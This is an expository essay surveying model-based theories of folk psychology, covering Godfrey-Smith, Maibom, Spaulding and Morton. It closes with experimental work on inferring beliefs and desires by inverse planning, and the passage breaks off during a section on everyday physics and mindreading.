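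The answer "Nothing" depends on what the name "folk psychology" covers, though. Godfrey-Smith says we needn't get distracted by whether it refers to the core model alone, the core model together with the construals people normally use, or a larger family of models. But his answer is right only for a model considered apart from its construals. If the name covers the construals people normally use, folk psychology is committed to whatever people normally take the model to show, and an eliminativist can ask whether they are right. Its commitments then depend on what people ordinarily do with the model. According to Godfrey-Smith, they construe it differently in different situations and often don't construe it at all.

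### The driver, the defendant, the dog and the marine

A driver on the freeway sees the car ahead slow down and move towards the left, and wonders whether its driver wants to turn. She needs to predict what he will do so that she can brake in time. It makes no difference to her whether he has just decided to turn or turns there every evening without thinking.

A jury may have to decide whether a defendant feared for his life when he fired the fatal shot. The jurors already know that he fired, so they don't need to predict his behaviour. They are trying to find out what was going on inside him, because the law treats a frightened man differently from a merely angry man who might have fired the same shot. Godfrey-Smith doesn't say whether they are justified in thinking that folk psychology can tell them this, only that they use it for the purpose. He suggests that people tend to adopt strong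 construals when they assign responsibility and can make do with weaker ones when they only want to predict. When they want an explanation, their construal may fall somewhere in between.

People also change their construal when they change the target. Someone can use the same model to make sense of what a neighbour, the neighbour's dog and a whole nation do. She may say that the neighbour wants a bigger garden, that the dog thinks there is a cat in the tree, and that the nation wants its islands back. But a nation's desire is not located in a single head, and few people will expect the dog's thought to have the precise content of a sentence about cats and trees. Godfrey-Smith says only that it will generally be natural to construe the model somewhat differently in these cases.

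His most detailed case is that of a US marine who applied for conscientious objector status early in April 2003, during the war in Iraq, because he didn't want to kill people. The marine had joined, as Godfrey-Smith understood it, in the autumn of 2002, when the war was already brewing. People naturally asked what he had been thinking when he joined. Anyone who asks this has begun to apply the folk-psychological model without yet choosing a version or a construal. They can already make some progress, for instance by supposing that he wanted a steady job and believed he would never have to fight.

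If somebody then asks how likely the marine thought a war was, they have moved to a version of the model with degrees of belief. If somebody suggests that he also wanted to please his father, they have only added to his profile. But somebody who asks what was going through his head on the day he signed, and whether the thought of killing ever occurred to him, is now treating the profile as an account of actual events in his mind. Godfrey-Smith argues that nobody need have meant it that way at the start. He concludes, more controversially, that many everyday ascriptions of belief have no definite truth conditions.

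He saw something similar among philosophers. In July 2003, at a conference for Philip Pettit at the Australian National University, the discussion after a talk by Tim Scanlon had gone deep into the demands of rationality that any believer has to meet, such as a responsibility to recognize reasons. Frank Jackson began a question by saying that he belonged to the faction that thinks it obvious that some non-human animals have beliefs. Godfrey-Smith describes the audience uncertainly shifting gears. Some may have firmly denied that animals have beliefs, but he thinks most of the audience accepted that it is sometimes reasonable to ascribe beliefs to cats and dogs, and realized that they had been thinking about a different kind of interpretation.

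One could say instead that "belief" has two senses and that the audience had switched from one to the other. Godfrey-Smith then asks whether people use a third sense for a three-year-old child, and how long the list of senses will be. One could also say that belief requires the demanding kind of rationality and that people talk loosely, for convenience, when they ascribe beliefs to dogs. He grants that philosophers can work out a story of this kind, and he refuses to put the burden of proof on either side. The anecdote therefore doesn't settle the matter. Neither do the cases of the driver and the jury, who might mean the same thing by "wants" or "fears" while caring about different details. But the cases do show that people use folk psychology for very different purposes without redefining their words, which is easy to explain if a model and its construal are separate.

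### How simulation and fear can enter

Simulationists also often say that people use their own minds as models of other people's, although Robert Gordon, one of the theory's founders, rejected this description. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes physical models, which are real objects used to represent other real objects, from theoretical models, which are imaginary. A biologist studying natural selection can grow bacteria in a dish, which is a physical model, or use equations to describe an imaginary population of bacteria, which is a theoretical model. For simulationists, the neighbour who predicts Anna uses his own reasoning mechanisms as a physical model of hers. In the basic form of Godfrey-Smith's view, he uses a theoretical model, an imaginary Anna separate from his own reasoning. This basic form belongs with theory-theory, and it lacks one attraction of simulation theory, that of explaining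 interpretation by an ability people need anyway.

But he thinks the two mechanisms can work together. Some modellers work from the bottom up, starting with ingredients instead of an equation, as scientists often do in computer simulations. An interpreter may have to do the same. Anna's neighbour may know that she is curious, a little frightened and fond of parcels without knowing any rule for what a person in that state will do. He can pretend to be in that state, reason from there without acting on the outcome, and find that he would call through the door and ask who is there. He then adds this to his profile of Anna.

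This partly fills the gap in the core model, since the interpreter's own mind can combine the ingredients when he knows no rule for combining them. Some parts of a single profile may come from general knowledge and others from simulation. Godfrey-Smith doesn't want to leave everything to simulation, and cites the psychologist Rebecca Saxe, who had argued that both old and new data strongly favour a substantial theoretical component. The mixed view is harder to test, however. If an interpreter can use either method for any part of a profile, almost any pattern of successes and mistakes will fit the view, unless someone also specifies when people use which method.

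The mixed view also helps answer an old complaint about theory-theory. Theory-theorists say that people posit mental states to explain behaviour, roughly as physicists posit particles. That sounds odd for states like anger, fear or pain, since nobody seems to need a theory to learn that they exist. Godfrey-Smith replies that the elements of the model can come from different places. To take an extreme possibility, people might experience fear, name it, and then use it when they interpret others. Once fear is in the model, however, they connect it with many other things, such as avoiding what one fears, hiding the fear from friends, or overestimating a danger, and much of this has little to do with what fear feels like.

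He offers all this as a hypothesis about competent adults, and leaves open how children acquire the model. He wondered whether they might learn to use it before they have any construal of it, but the psychologist Alison Gopnik told him she didn't think the evidence supported this. Maibom pointed out that a model-based view is compatible with many accounts of how children develop.

### Jones and his commentary

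Half a century earlier, Sellars had described theories in which a model comes with a statement of its limits. He thought scientists usually start a theory from familiar objects that behave in familiar ways, rather than from abstract postulates, and suppose that what they want to explain arises from something of the same sort. They also supply a commentary that limits the analogy between the familiar objects and the ones the theory introduces, though not precisely or in every respect.

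A hungry man may say "Here is an edible object" and eat it, or he may eat it in silence. Jones, the genius in Sellars's fable, proposes that in both cases the real cause of the man's eating, given his hunger, is an inner utterance of that sentence. Jones models thoughts on speech aloud, so he can describe them as he already describes speech, as having meanings and being about things. In his commentary he adds that no hidden tongue is wagging and that the inner speech makes no sound. He doesn't have to decide what thoughts are made of, and Sellars allows that scientists may later identify them with events in the cerebral cortex.

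Godfrey-Smith lists Sellars's essay among his references but doesn't discuss Jones. Like Sellars, he uses the word "commentaries" for the claims that accompany a scientific model, but he keeps them separate from the model and thinks that interpreters often have none. Sellars counts the commentary as part of Jones's theory, which makes the theory definite enough about people to be false. On Sellars's account, an eliminativist can therefore still argue that Jones was wrong.

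They also differ on how people come to know their own minds. In the fable, Jones first teaches everyone to use his theory on one another. He then trains them to report their own thoughts, applauding anyone who says "I am thinking that *p*" when their behaviour supports it and frowning when it doesn't. Sellars also traces concepts of sensation to a theory, and he would have counted the idea that people simply experience fear and label it as part of what he called the Myth of the Given. Godfrey-Smith doesn't need to settle the question, since on his view the element becomes part of the model however people first acquired it.

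### Grice's imaginary creatures

Godfrey-Smith traces talk of models among philosophers of action at least in part to Paul Grice's presidential address to the American Philosophical Association in the mid-1970s. Grice didn't want to rely only on intuitions about when we would use psychological words, so he proposed constructing a sequence of imaginary creatures called pirots. The simplest absorb energy without moving, others only have to change their posture, and others have to search for energy because its sources are sometimes scarce. The sequence ends with rational pirots, which can cope with an indefinite variety of environments. At each stage the philosopher asks what psychology the creature would need to survive, compares the result with what we say about real creatures, and revises the design if they don't match.

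For Godfrey-Smith, the important part is Grice's claim that we can understand concepts such as belief only, or at least best, through the features of simplified, imaginary agents. Anybody might imagine such agents without making that claim. Grice was closer to the older picture in another respect. A set of reading notes on his address, *Philosophical psychology should define psychological concepts by their roles in psychological laws*, quotes him as holding that we explicate these concepts by specifying "the laws or quasi-laws in which they figure". His imaginary creatures obey laws, much as Churchland's reasoners do, and he seems not to have had the idea of a construal.

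Peter Menzies was developing a view like Godfrey-Smith's at about the same time, with a slightly different concept of a model, and published it in *Reasons and Causes Revisited* (2010). Godfrey-Smith sees parts of his own account as another way of developing the themes of Dennett's 1981 essay *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology*. People talked informally of a "belief-desire model" before any of them wrote, but most meant only that they were simplifying or didn't want to commit themselves.

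### Philosophers who add to the model

Godfrey-Smith thinks that many philosophers who write about action, motivation or moral psychology are making new versions of the ordinary model, although they describe their work as uncovering the structure of our concepts. On his account, they clean up the ordinary model, trim it, and add new parts that weren't already implicit in ordinary people's understanding.

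A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want one. Philosophers call the second desire a higher-order attitude, and some have built long hierarchies of such attitudes to explain what it is to act of one's own free will or to stand behind what one does. If they were uncovering a concept, they could test the hierarchy by asking whether it agrees with what competent speakers would say. If they are building a model, they must also say what the added levels are supposed to help us understand and which features of real smokers, if any, those levels correspond to. Godfrey-Smith suspects that philosophers are reluctant to admit that they are adding things because it would then be unclear what the additions should be judged against.

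Ordinary speakers will probably recognize the smoker immediately, which suggests that they could already understand the first step of the hierarchy. Godfrey-Smith's claim is more plausible for the fourth or fifth level, which hardly anyone outside philosophy has thought about. He gives no detailed case study, but notes that Michael Bratman explicitly used Grice's method in work on action in 2000, though without a general account of what models are for. He suggests that philosophers of action could treat their more elaborate structures as "model-bound" and then ask how these structures are meant to relate to real people, as a biologist would ask how an infinite population relates to real ones.

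## Maibom's account of a family of models and the skill of applying them

Heidi Maibom compared folk psychology with scientific models in *The Mindreader and the Scientist* (2003), two years before Godfrey-Smith's article. She wanted to explain how ordinary people could know a theory of the mind when they can hardly state any of it. In later papers she added models that contain no mental states and came to treat skill in applying models as part of folk psychology.

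### Why people can't state the laws

Grammar presents a similar puzzle. Most speakers of English will shorten "Who do you want to invite?" to "Who do you wanna invite?", but they won't shorten "Who do you want to win?" to "Who do you wanna win?" Few of them can say why. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition say that in the second question "who" leaves a silent gap, called a wh-trace, between "want" and "to", and that this gap blocks the contraction. Speakers know about the gap only tacitly, which is how theory-theorists usually suppose people know folk psychology. Stich and Nichols, for example, wrote that a person may be able to state some of the rules he uses, but more often has no conscious access to them.

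Maibom (2000) began her doctoral thesis hoping to show that folk psychology is an innate theory that people know tacitly, but ended by arguing that they don't know it tacitly. She used wh-traces as her example of tacit knowledge and considered three accounts of what such knowledge is. For Chomsky, it consists of representations that affect thought and behaviour but stay unconscious. For Stich, it is also largely isolated from a person's other beliefs. Martin Davies thought that people can have such information without having the concepts needed to believe it.

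Folk psychology fits none of these descriptions. People agree, when asked, that those who want something usually try to get it, and they often make such remarks unprompted. They also combine these generalizations freely with other information. A woman who reads that tired people misjudge risks can use this the same evening to understand her husband's driving.

At that stage Maibom still thought that a theory consists of lawlike generalizations. This made people's knowledge of the mind look oddly limited, because they can state only a few generalizations about it, most of them trivial. "People usually try to get what they want" doesn't help predict whether Anna will open her door. "Frightened people don't open doors" is more informative, but it has obvious exceptions.

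In 2003 Maibom replaced the laws with models in Giere's sense. Anna's neighbour can describe what a frightened person who expects a parcel might do, and judge whether Anna is like that, without a law about frightened people. Similarly, a physicist can use an ideal pendulum without a law that holds for every real one. Maibom concluded that this is ordinary knowledge, which people can put into words if they have time to reflect. She also used Giere's account to explain the idealizations in folk psychology.

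Godfrey-Smith accepted Maibom's criticisms but noted that they remove only one argument for tacit knowledge. He left open whether people know their models tacitly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to both of them the view that people build and use models by "tacit or unconscious processes", which is hard to reconcile with Maibom's 2003 argument.

People's difficulty in stating laws also does not support models in particular. Simulationists expect the same difficulty, because they think people do not need laws. Maibom showed how theory-theorists can explain the difficulty without appealing to tacit knowledge, but this gives simulationists no reason to change their minds.

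### A waiter approaches a table

In *Social Systems* (2007), Maibom argued that what people know about one another lies on a continuum from behavioural models to fully psychological ones, with social models in between. Behavioural models deal with types of behaviour, such as reaching for a cup. Social models represent a social arrangement by its overall purpose and the roles people have in it. Andrews, in *The Folk Psychological Spiral*, cites Maibom's paper for the claim that people can predict what others will do from social structures, without ascribing propositional attitudes to them. Philosophers had often assumed that predicting other people well requires considering their beliefs and desires.

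Suppose a woman has ordered fish in a restaurant. A waiter comes out of the kitchen and walks towards her table with a plate.

With a behavioural model, she can expect him to keep walking, go round a chair in his way, and put the plate down on something flat. She could expect the same of anybody carrying a plate, even if she had never heard of restaurants. But she can't tell whether he will put it on her table or the one behind her, and she doesn't know that somebody will want her to pay.

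With a social model, she knows that a restaurant exists to sell meals, that customers order and pay for them, and that waiters bring them. She can expect him to put the fish in front of her, not eat it himself, and to come back later with the bill. She also knows to move her glass to make room. None of this requires her to know anything about him in particular. But her model covers only what waiters are supposed to do, so if he puts down a steak, she can tell that something has gone wrong but not what.

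With a psychological model, she can work out what went wrong. She remembers that she changed tables after ordering, and supposes that the waiter thinks the person at this table ordered steak. She can then predict that he will give her fish to whoever now has her old table, and that he will take the steak away if she explains. But to do this she needed information about the waiter that customers rarely have. If she had decided that he disliked her and brought the steak out of spite, she would have predicted his behavior less accurately than somebody who knew only how restaurants work.

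The psychological model also depends on the social one. The waiter's belief about the steak brings him to her table only because he is working there, and she doesn't need to ask why he wants strangers to eat.

A theory-theorist could object that the social model is only an abbreviation, because the woman may tacitly ascribe to every waiter a desire to do his job and some beliefs about how to do it. But these ascriptions seem to add little, since she would need to know how restaurants work to choose them, and that knowledge already lets her predict what the waiter will do. The objection is stronger near the middle of the continuum. Someone who expects waiters to be friendly because they want tips has put a desire into the role, and it is unclear whether this person is using a social model or a simple psychological one.

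### Knowing when a model applies

The woman in the restaurant also has to choose a model and fit it to what she sees. She needs to notice the waiter's glance at the window table and ignore his humming. Maibom's *In Defence of (Model) Theory Theory* (2009) treats folk psychology as knowledge of models together with practical skill in applying them. The paper defends theory-theory against, among others, philosophers who think people learn to understand one another mainly through stories about why people act.

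According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Maibom argued that people adjust to each case by using knowledge of its context that a core theory of mind can't supply. Godfrey-Smith also discusses facility with a model, but he is mostly interested in what it leaves undecided, while Maibom wanted to show how people get particular cases right.

There is good reason to call this a skill, because if people always needed another model to choose the right one, they could never begin. Gilbert Ryle made a similar point about rules in the 1940s. But the account now relies heavily on this skill, and calling it a skill doesn't explain it. Someone who says that the woman succeeded because she had the right model and knew how to apply it hasn't yet explained how she knew. A psychologist would want to know what she attends to, how she improves with practice and what sorts of mistakes she makes.

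Marc Slors (2012) raised a different worry, which he called the model-model fallacy. A philosopher can describe almost any smooth social exchange as if the people in it were ascribing mental states to each other. The description may be useful, but it is a mistake to infer from it that the people really were doing this. Perhaps the woman only saw a plate coming and moved her glass. Maibom is less open to this objection than most theory-theorists, since she can say that the woman used a behavioural or social model. But the same question arises about these models, because it isn't obvious that moving a glass out of the way requires one.

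### Where Maibom and Godfrey-Smith differ

Maibom linked Giere's account to the semantic view, on which all scientific theories are families of models. In her thesis, she had insisted that a theory must contain lawlike generalizations, because otherwise any body of knowledge would count as a theory and simulation theory might become a kind of theory-theory. If a theory is a family of models, she can drop this requirement and remain a theory-theorist.

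Godfrey-Smith thinks Maibom's alliance with the semantic view limits her account. He says that because defenders of that view want a strict fit between a model and its target, her account has no place for construals. He thinks it may also have no place for a mixture of theory and simulation.

Maibom's different kinds of model can explain some of the differences that Godfrey-Smith explains with construals. On his account, the driver on the freeway and the jurors use the same core model, but the jurors construe it more strongly. Maibom could say that the driver mostly uses a social model of traffic, while the jurors need a psychological model of the defendant. This seems a better description of the driver, who may be relying on little more than what people in the left lane usually do. But suppose two jurors agree that the defendant was afraid, and only one of them takes this to be a claim about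 an event in the defendant's head when he fired. They are using the same psychological model but construing it differently.

Maibom's account is closer to Godfrey-Smith's than it first appears, because she also holds that people form hypotheses about how a model fits somebody, and that two people can form different hypotheses with the same model. But her account leaves out the case that interests Godfrey-Smith most, in which someone uses a model productively without having settled on any such hypothesis. This difference matters for whether folk psychology can turn out to be false.

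### Spaulding's profiles

Shannon Spaulding adopted parts of both accounts in her book *How We Understand Others* (2018). She calls her view Model Theory and summarizes it in a blog post of the same name. On her view, we read someone's mind by applying a model psychological profile, which we build on the core that Godfrey-Smith described. We add what we know about social norms, institutions and roles, the person's history and character, and the groups the person belongs to, including stereotypes and prejudices. A profile can be a rough sketch made on the spot or a detailed picture built up over years. We may be unable to describe it, and simply see somebody as a familiar type.

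Spaulding thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to people who are trying to ascribe beliefs accurately. How much detail we put into a profile of someone depends on what we want from it. If a mistake would have serious consequences, if we care about the person, or if the situation is very unusual, we tend to build a detailed profile and check it against what the person does. If speed matters more, we use a rough one.

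Group membership affects what goes into the sketch. We tend to assume that people we see as members of our own group think, feel and act roughly as we do, and we rely on stereotypes for people we see as outsiders. When we mainly want to protect our opinion of ourselves or our group, we choose a profile that lets us excuse or dismiss what the person did.

In the restaurant, a customer in a hurry needs almost no profile of the waiter. If she is a student who waits on tables herself, she may assume that he is tired and hates the music. If she looks down on waiters, she may blame the mistake with the steak on laziness. The manager who has to decide whether to dismiss him will want to know much more, including whether he had made the same mistake before and what he thought he was doing.

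Spaulding also holds that some elements of the core model are innate, because this would explain why basic features of folk psychology seem to be common across cultures. This reason is weak by itself, because people everywhere have to anticipate what others will do, and they may have arrived at similar solutions and taught them to their children. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has argued that people learn to read minds through culture, much as they learn to read print.

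Spaulding's view is harder to combine with simulation than Godfrey-Smith's. A reader of her post suggested that a model of a group might just be a set of instructions for simulating its members, such as "turn up the anger". Spaulding answered that models can include some simulation, but she thought the main attraction of simulation theory was that it requires so little information, and that a simulationist who added stereotypes would lose that advantage. If I predict what a waiter will do by asking what I would do, I shouldn't use my stereotypes of waiters, because they play no part in my own decisions.

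### What the reviewers objected to

In his review of *How We Understand Others*, Joshua Shepherd asked what rules determine how detailed a profile will be, and whether psychologists have enough data to support an account of those rules. Spaulding lists factors that affect the level of detail, such as stakes and group membership, but she doesn't explain how they combine, for instance when the stakes are high and the other person is an outsider. Unless she settles such cases in advance, she can explain either result, attributing a detailed profile to high stakes and a crude one to prejudice.

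Shepherd also doubted whether we can always separate building a model from using it. Spaulding says we can use the same model to classify what somebody does, confirm a stereotype, or make a quick prediction. But if our goals and prejudices also influence how we build the model, often without our noticing, it is hard to tell whether two uses involve the same model. This is less of a problem for Godfrey-Smith, who distinguishes versions of the model by their structure. Shepherd further wondered whether our main aim is to understand other minds. On a rival view, which Tadeusz Zawidzki calls mindshaping, much of what we do is make one another conform to rules we only half understand.

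Evan Westra, in *When is mindreading accurate?*, objected mainly to Spaulding's pessimism about how often we get other people right. Assuming that others share our beliefs is usually safe, because most of our beliefs are as ordinary as the belief that today is Tuesday. Some stereotypes are also true. Westra's example is that most American academics are liberal, so using this stereotype to guess an American academic's view on gun control will usually give the right answer. He grants that relying on an accurate stereotype can still be morally wrong, since it can fail to respect somebody as an individual.

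Westra thinks the extra effort we put into a detailed profile improves the precision of our predictions more than their accuracy. If it rains on the morning of 3 July, a forecast of rain in July and a forecast of rain that morning were both right. Only the more precise forecast would have helped anyone plan a wedding, but it was also more likely to be wrong. Similarly, a customer who expects the waiter to bring food is almost certain to be right but has learned very little.

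This correction leaves most of Model Theory intact. Westra himself describes our quick methods as producing sparse models of other people, and his distinction gives Spaulding a better account of what we gain by adding detail. He also points out that a long list of biases can't show that mindreading is generally unreliable, just as a long list of optical illusions can't show that eyesight is. To show that, psychologists would need a way to measure mindreading's accuracy, which he argues they don't yet have. The lack of such a measure counts equally against confident claims that mindreading is reliable.

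### Does the family have any unity

Maibom's continuum and Spaulding's profiles cover so much that it is unclear whether they describe a single ability, and Adam Morton suggests in *Folk psychology does not exist* that there may be no such ability. Someone lost in a strange city wants to know whom it is safe to ask for directions, a shoplifter wonders whether the assistant saw him, and a couple considering an expensive house want to know whether enough people will be willing to pay as much for it in five years. Morton argues that people manage such situations with a loose bundle of abilities, each of which has other uses.

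One of these is the ability to recognize danger, which also protects people from fierce dogs and landslides. Another is the ability to coordinate with others. A dancer, for example, may make the right step without forming any belief about her partner. People also catch one another's moods, sometimes without knowing whose mood they have caught. And they can work out what it would be rational to do, an ability they use mostly for their own decisions.

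Morton thinks this looks like one ability because of the vocabulary of belief, desire and emotion, which he calls "a drop of glue". The vocabulary lets people connect their various abilities and practise applying them to one another, but it is rarely enough on its own to predict what someone will do. For example, you might expect a woman to go downtown by train because she likes scenery and the view from the bus is worse. But you have already ruled out that she will run or hitchhike, perhaps because of what you know of her character, and you may be unable to say how. Morton compares folk psychology to a constellation, a pattern that strikes us as important although its stars have little to do with one another. He thinks we should take this possibility seriously but does not claim to have proved it.

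The model view does not cover some of the abilities Morton describes. A person who catches a friend's gloom, for example, isn't using a model, because she hasn't represented the friend by means of anything. This is no objection to Godfrey-Smith, who claimed only that one aspect of folk-psychological skill is like facility with a model. It is more of a problem for anyone who, like Spaulding, wants a general theory of how people understand each other.

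The models people use can still form a family in the way that one-locus models in biology do, by sharing ingredients and a way of combining them. Psychological models fit this description reasonably well. They all contain states such as beliefs, desires and fears, which together lead to action, and people use them by ascribing those states to somebody. Behavioural models have different ingredients and apply just as well to a dog crossing a room. Social models are made up of purposes and roles. If a model must include mental states to be folk-psychological, Maibom's continuum is a family of models for anticipating people, and folk psychology is only part of it.

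Spaulding draws the boundary in much the same place. In the comments on her post *A Broader Conception of Mindreading*, she says that mindreading is still the ascription of mental states, though we do it for many purposes besides explanation and prediction. She would count many judgements of character as mindreading. When we call a woman nurturing, we are partly saying something about what she wants and cares about. By this test, a stereotype of mothers as nurturing belongs to folk psychology, but the expectation that a waiter will bring the bill doesn't. The tip-seeking waiter remains a borderline case, as one would expect on a continuum.

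Morton could reply that the shared ingredients are less uniform than they look. On a wet night you may want to get home dry, and also want your lottery ticket to win five million dollars. You would walk ten miles in the rain for the money, so in one sense you want the money more. But getting soaked would upset you, while losing the lottery would hardly bother you, so in another sense you want to get home dry more. People use "want" for both and rely on the listener to work out which sense they mean. Godfrey-Smith can treat these as different versions of the model, but only if people use a limited number of them.

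Morton also leaves open how much people differ in the abilities they combine. They may all use roughly the same abilities in roughly the same proportions, or one person may rely heavily on reasoning about what is rational while another picks up moods and does what seems appropriate. In the second case, two customers might give the same explanation of the waiter's mistake but reach it in quite different ways. They would still share a model in the sense that each could follow and correct the other's description of the waiter, but that would tell a psychologist very little about how either of them had worked it out.

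## Evidence that people use models to interpret one another

The cases of the waiter, the driver and the marine make the model view plausible, but philosophers who think people interpret one another using laws or simulation can also describe all three. Choosing between the views requires observations that one predicts and another doesn't.

If people apply a fixed set of laws, they should reason about others in the same way whatever their purpose, and anyone who breaks a law should puzzle them until they find an excuse that the "barring" clause allows. If people simulate, their predictions should go wrong mainly when they start from the wrong information, for instance when they forget that the other person doesn't share their knowledge. They shouldn't be wrong about how other people reason, since they use their own reasoning to make the prediction. If people use models, their judgements should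 match what a simplified imaginary person would do, even where real people behave differently. They should also switch models as their purposes change and, according to Spaulding's Model Theory, build more detailed ones when the stakes are high.

These predictions overlap. Laws with enough exceptions can yield the same judgements as a family of models, and an interpreter can use simulation to work out what an imaginary person would do. An experiment may therefore count against one form of a view but not another.

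### Working back from an action to a wish

People plan by working out what to do from what they want and believe. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that observers run this reasoning backwards, working out what someone wanted and believed from what she did. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, gave an account of this kind that covers what the agent wants, sees and believes.

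Here is a simplified version of their main example, with invented numbers. A hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He thinks there is a 50% chance that a Mexican truck is parked behind the building, where he can't see it. Lunch from his favourite truck is worth 10 to him and lunch from the other is worth 4. Walking to the Korean truck subtracts 1 from his total, walking round the building subtracts 2, and coming back from there to the Korean truck subtracts another 2. An observer initially thinks the student is equally likely to prefer either food. The student walks round the building.

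1. The observer works out what each choice would be worth to him. If he prefers Mexican food, going straight to the Korean truck is worth 4 − 1 = 3, and looking behind the building is worth ½(10 − 2) + ½(4 − 4) = 4. If he prefers Korean food, going straight there is worth 10 − 1 = 9, and looking first is worth only 10 − 4 = 6, since he would come back whatever he found.
2. She turns these values into probabilities. People don't always choose what is best for them, so she makes the probability of each choice proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. A student who prefers Mexican food then looks behind the building with probability *e*⁴/(*e*⁴ + *e*³), or about 0.73. One who prefers Korean food does so with probability *e*⁶/(*e*⁶ + *e*⁹), or about 0.05.
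3. She applies Bayes's rule. The probability that he prefers Mexican food is now (0.5 × 0.73)/(0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.05), or about 0.94.

The observer may also be unsure what the student believed. If he had given the Mexican truck one chance in ten of being there, looking for it would have been worth 0.8, and even a lover of Mexican food would have looked only about 10 per cent of the time. Suppose she starts with four equally likely possibilities: he prefers one food or the other, and he thinks the chance is either one in two or one in ten. His walk round the building raises the probability that he prefers Mexican food from 50 to about 90 per cent, and the probability that he thought the chance was one in two from 50 to about 84 per cent. She learns about both his wishes and his beliefs from a single action, because he was unlikely to walk round the building unless he both preferred Mexican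 food and thought the truck had a good chance of being there.

Baker and colleagues multiply the values in the second step by a number, β (1 in the example), which controls how reliably the agent picks the best option. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses the same two-way calculation, from goals and beliefs to actions and back, but starts from the estimated cost of the best plan for reaching a goal.

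### Sixteen people and seventy-three lunches

In their first experiment, Baker and colleagues showed seventeen people from MIT short animations of a student looking for lunch on a campus with two parking spots and three possible food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican. They excluded one person who misunderstood the instructions. Participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed at the start about the parking spot he couldn't see.

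In one animation, a man walks past the Korean food truck, finds the Lebanese truck behind the building, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that he liked Mexican food best and had probably expected to find the Mexican truck, although the animation never showed one. An observer who assumed that people want whatever they walk towards could not have reached this judgement.

The second experiment reversed the task. A man prefers an Afghan food cart to a Burmese one and a Burmese one to a Colombian one, but the Afghan and Burmese carts may be closed. The participants, 176 Americans recruited online, saw only his path and rated the likelihood of each of the six possible arrangements of the carts. On one path he sees the north spot from the entrance, walks until he can see the west spot, and returns to eat at the north one. Nearly everyone put the Burmese cart in the north, the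 Afghan one in the west and the Colombian one in the east. If the western cart had been the Colombian one, he would have gone on to look for the Afghan cart in the east, so the western cart must have been the Afghan one, and it must have been closed.

Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with the output of their own computer program and three simpler rivals. In one rival, the agent always knows where everything is, and in another, walking takes him no effort. The third left out mental states and used only cues in his movements, such as whether he had walked towards a truck. The table gives the median correlations between each program's predictions and people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match, for scenarios that the researchers had not used to adjust the programs.

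| Program | Wishes (experiment 1) | Beliefs (experiment 1) | Positions of the carts (experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The full program did best overall, but a program based on movement cues predicted the belief ratings just as well. Baker and colleagues reply that the cue program's predictions mostly fell into two clusters, and that they had to fit it separately to each experiment, with 10 adjustable weights in the first and 48 in the second. Their own program carried over to the second experiment, which they had not designed it for. This is a good reply, though the estimate of 0.61 is very uncertain (95 per cent interval 0.10 to 0.83).

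The figure of 0.91 for wishes is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it mainly reflects differences between seven types of path. Once the researchers controlled for type, the program's predictions for the 73 individual scenarios had almost no relation to people's ratings of wishes. The experiment also had participants rate beliefs on a scale. This assumes the version of folk psychology with degrees of belief, so the experiment can't show that people use that version unprompted.

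The experiments give good reason to think that people relate perception, belief, desire and effort when they interpret simple movements. They are much weaker evidence about whether people do this with laws or with models. The program's equations could be laws that people take to be true of everyone, or a description of an imaginary rational agent whom real people resemble to some extent. These readings have different implications when somebody behaves foolishly, but Baker and colleagues excluded five of their 78 scenarios from the analysis because those five didn't fit the assumption that the agent was rational.

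Psychologists have shown that people often fail to maximize expected value, and these findings surprise us. Baker and colleagues suggest this is because we expect others, and ourselves, to be more rational than we are. People would have this expectation if they understood each other through a model of an idealized agent, but also if they believed a false law about human rationality.

Later researchers have applied the approach more widely. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, in *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*, consider cases in which nobody sees the action, as when we infer from a chewed pencil that its owner was anxious, or from an open door that somebody left in a hurry. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) examines how people in relationships deal with each other.

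Inverse planning is compatible with both theory-theory and simulation theory. Baker and colleagues describe people as having an intuitive theory of agents. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes the observer as inverting her own way of choosing actions, which is much closer to simulation. Both descriptions fit the same equations, because the observer can calculate a student's lunch plans from general knowledge about planners or by planning her own lunch.

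### Mistakes that simulation doesn't predict

Rebecca Saxe, one of Baker's co-authors, had already argued against pure simulation in *Against Simulation: The Argument from Error* (2005). If people interpreted others only by running their own minds, they might start from the wrong information, but we wouldn't expect them to make systematic mistakes about how minds work. Saxe argued that both children and adults make such mistakes.

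An experiment by the psychologist Ted Ruffman gives clear evidence that children don't always interpret others by simulating them. A child knows that somebody has taken a green sweet from a dish of red and green ones and hidden it in a bag. A doll knows which dish the sweet came from but hasn't seen its colour, and the child is asked what colour the doll thinks it is. A child who put herself in the doll's place would say that the doll can't tell, or would say green if she forgot to set aside what she knew. Young children tended to say red, as if they believed that anyone who doesn't know something must get it wrong. They don't reason like this when they are ignorant themselves, so they can't have got the answer by simulating the doll.

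Adults have mistaken ideas about minds as well. In 1999 Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich reported that people overestimate how self-serving others will be when they divide credit and blame.

A simulationist can reply that people sometimes simulate and sometimes rely on rules of thumb, but then she has accepted a mixed view like Godfrey-Smith's. Saxe's argument is strong against the view that people understand one another only by simulation. It doesn't help us decide whether they use laws or models, because "ignorant people get it wrong" could be a false law or a crude assumption in a child's model of other people.

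### More than one model in one person

People's mistakes can also help to identify the model they use. *The Myth of Mindreading* (Butterfill 2022) draws a comparison with everyday physics. People track objects launched horizontally quite well but have trouble with objects launched vertically. Psychologists can explain such odd limits by supposing that people rely on a model in which a moving object carries an impetus that gradually runs out. Butterfill defines a model as a way the world could be, and identifies the model a person relies on by asking what the world would have to be like for her never to make a mistake.

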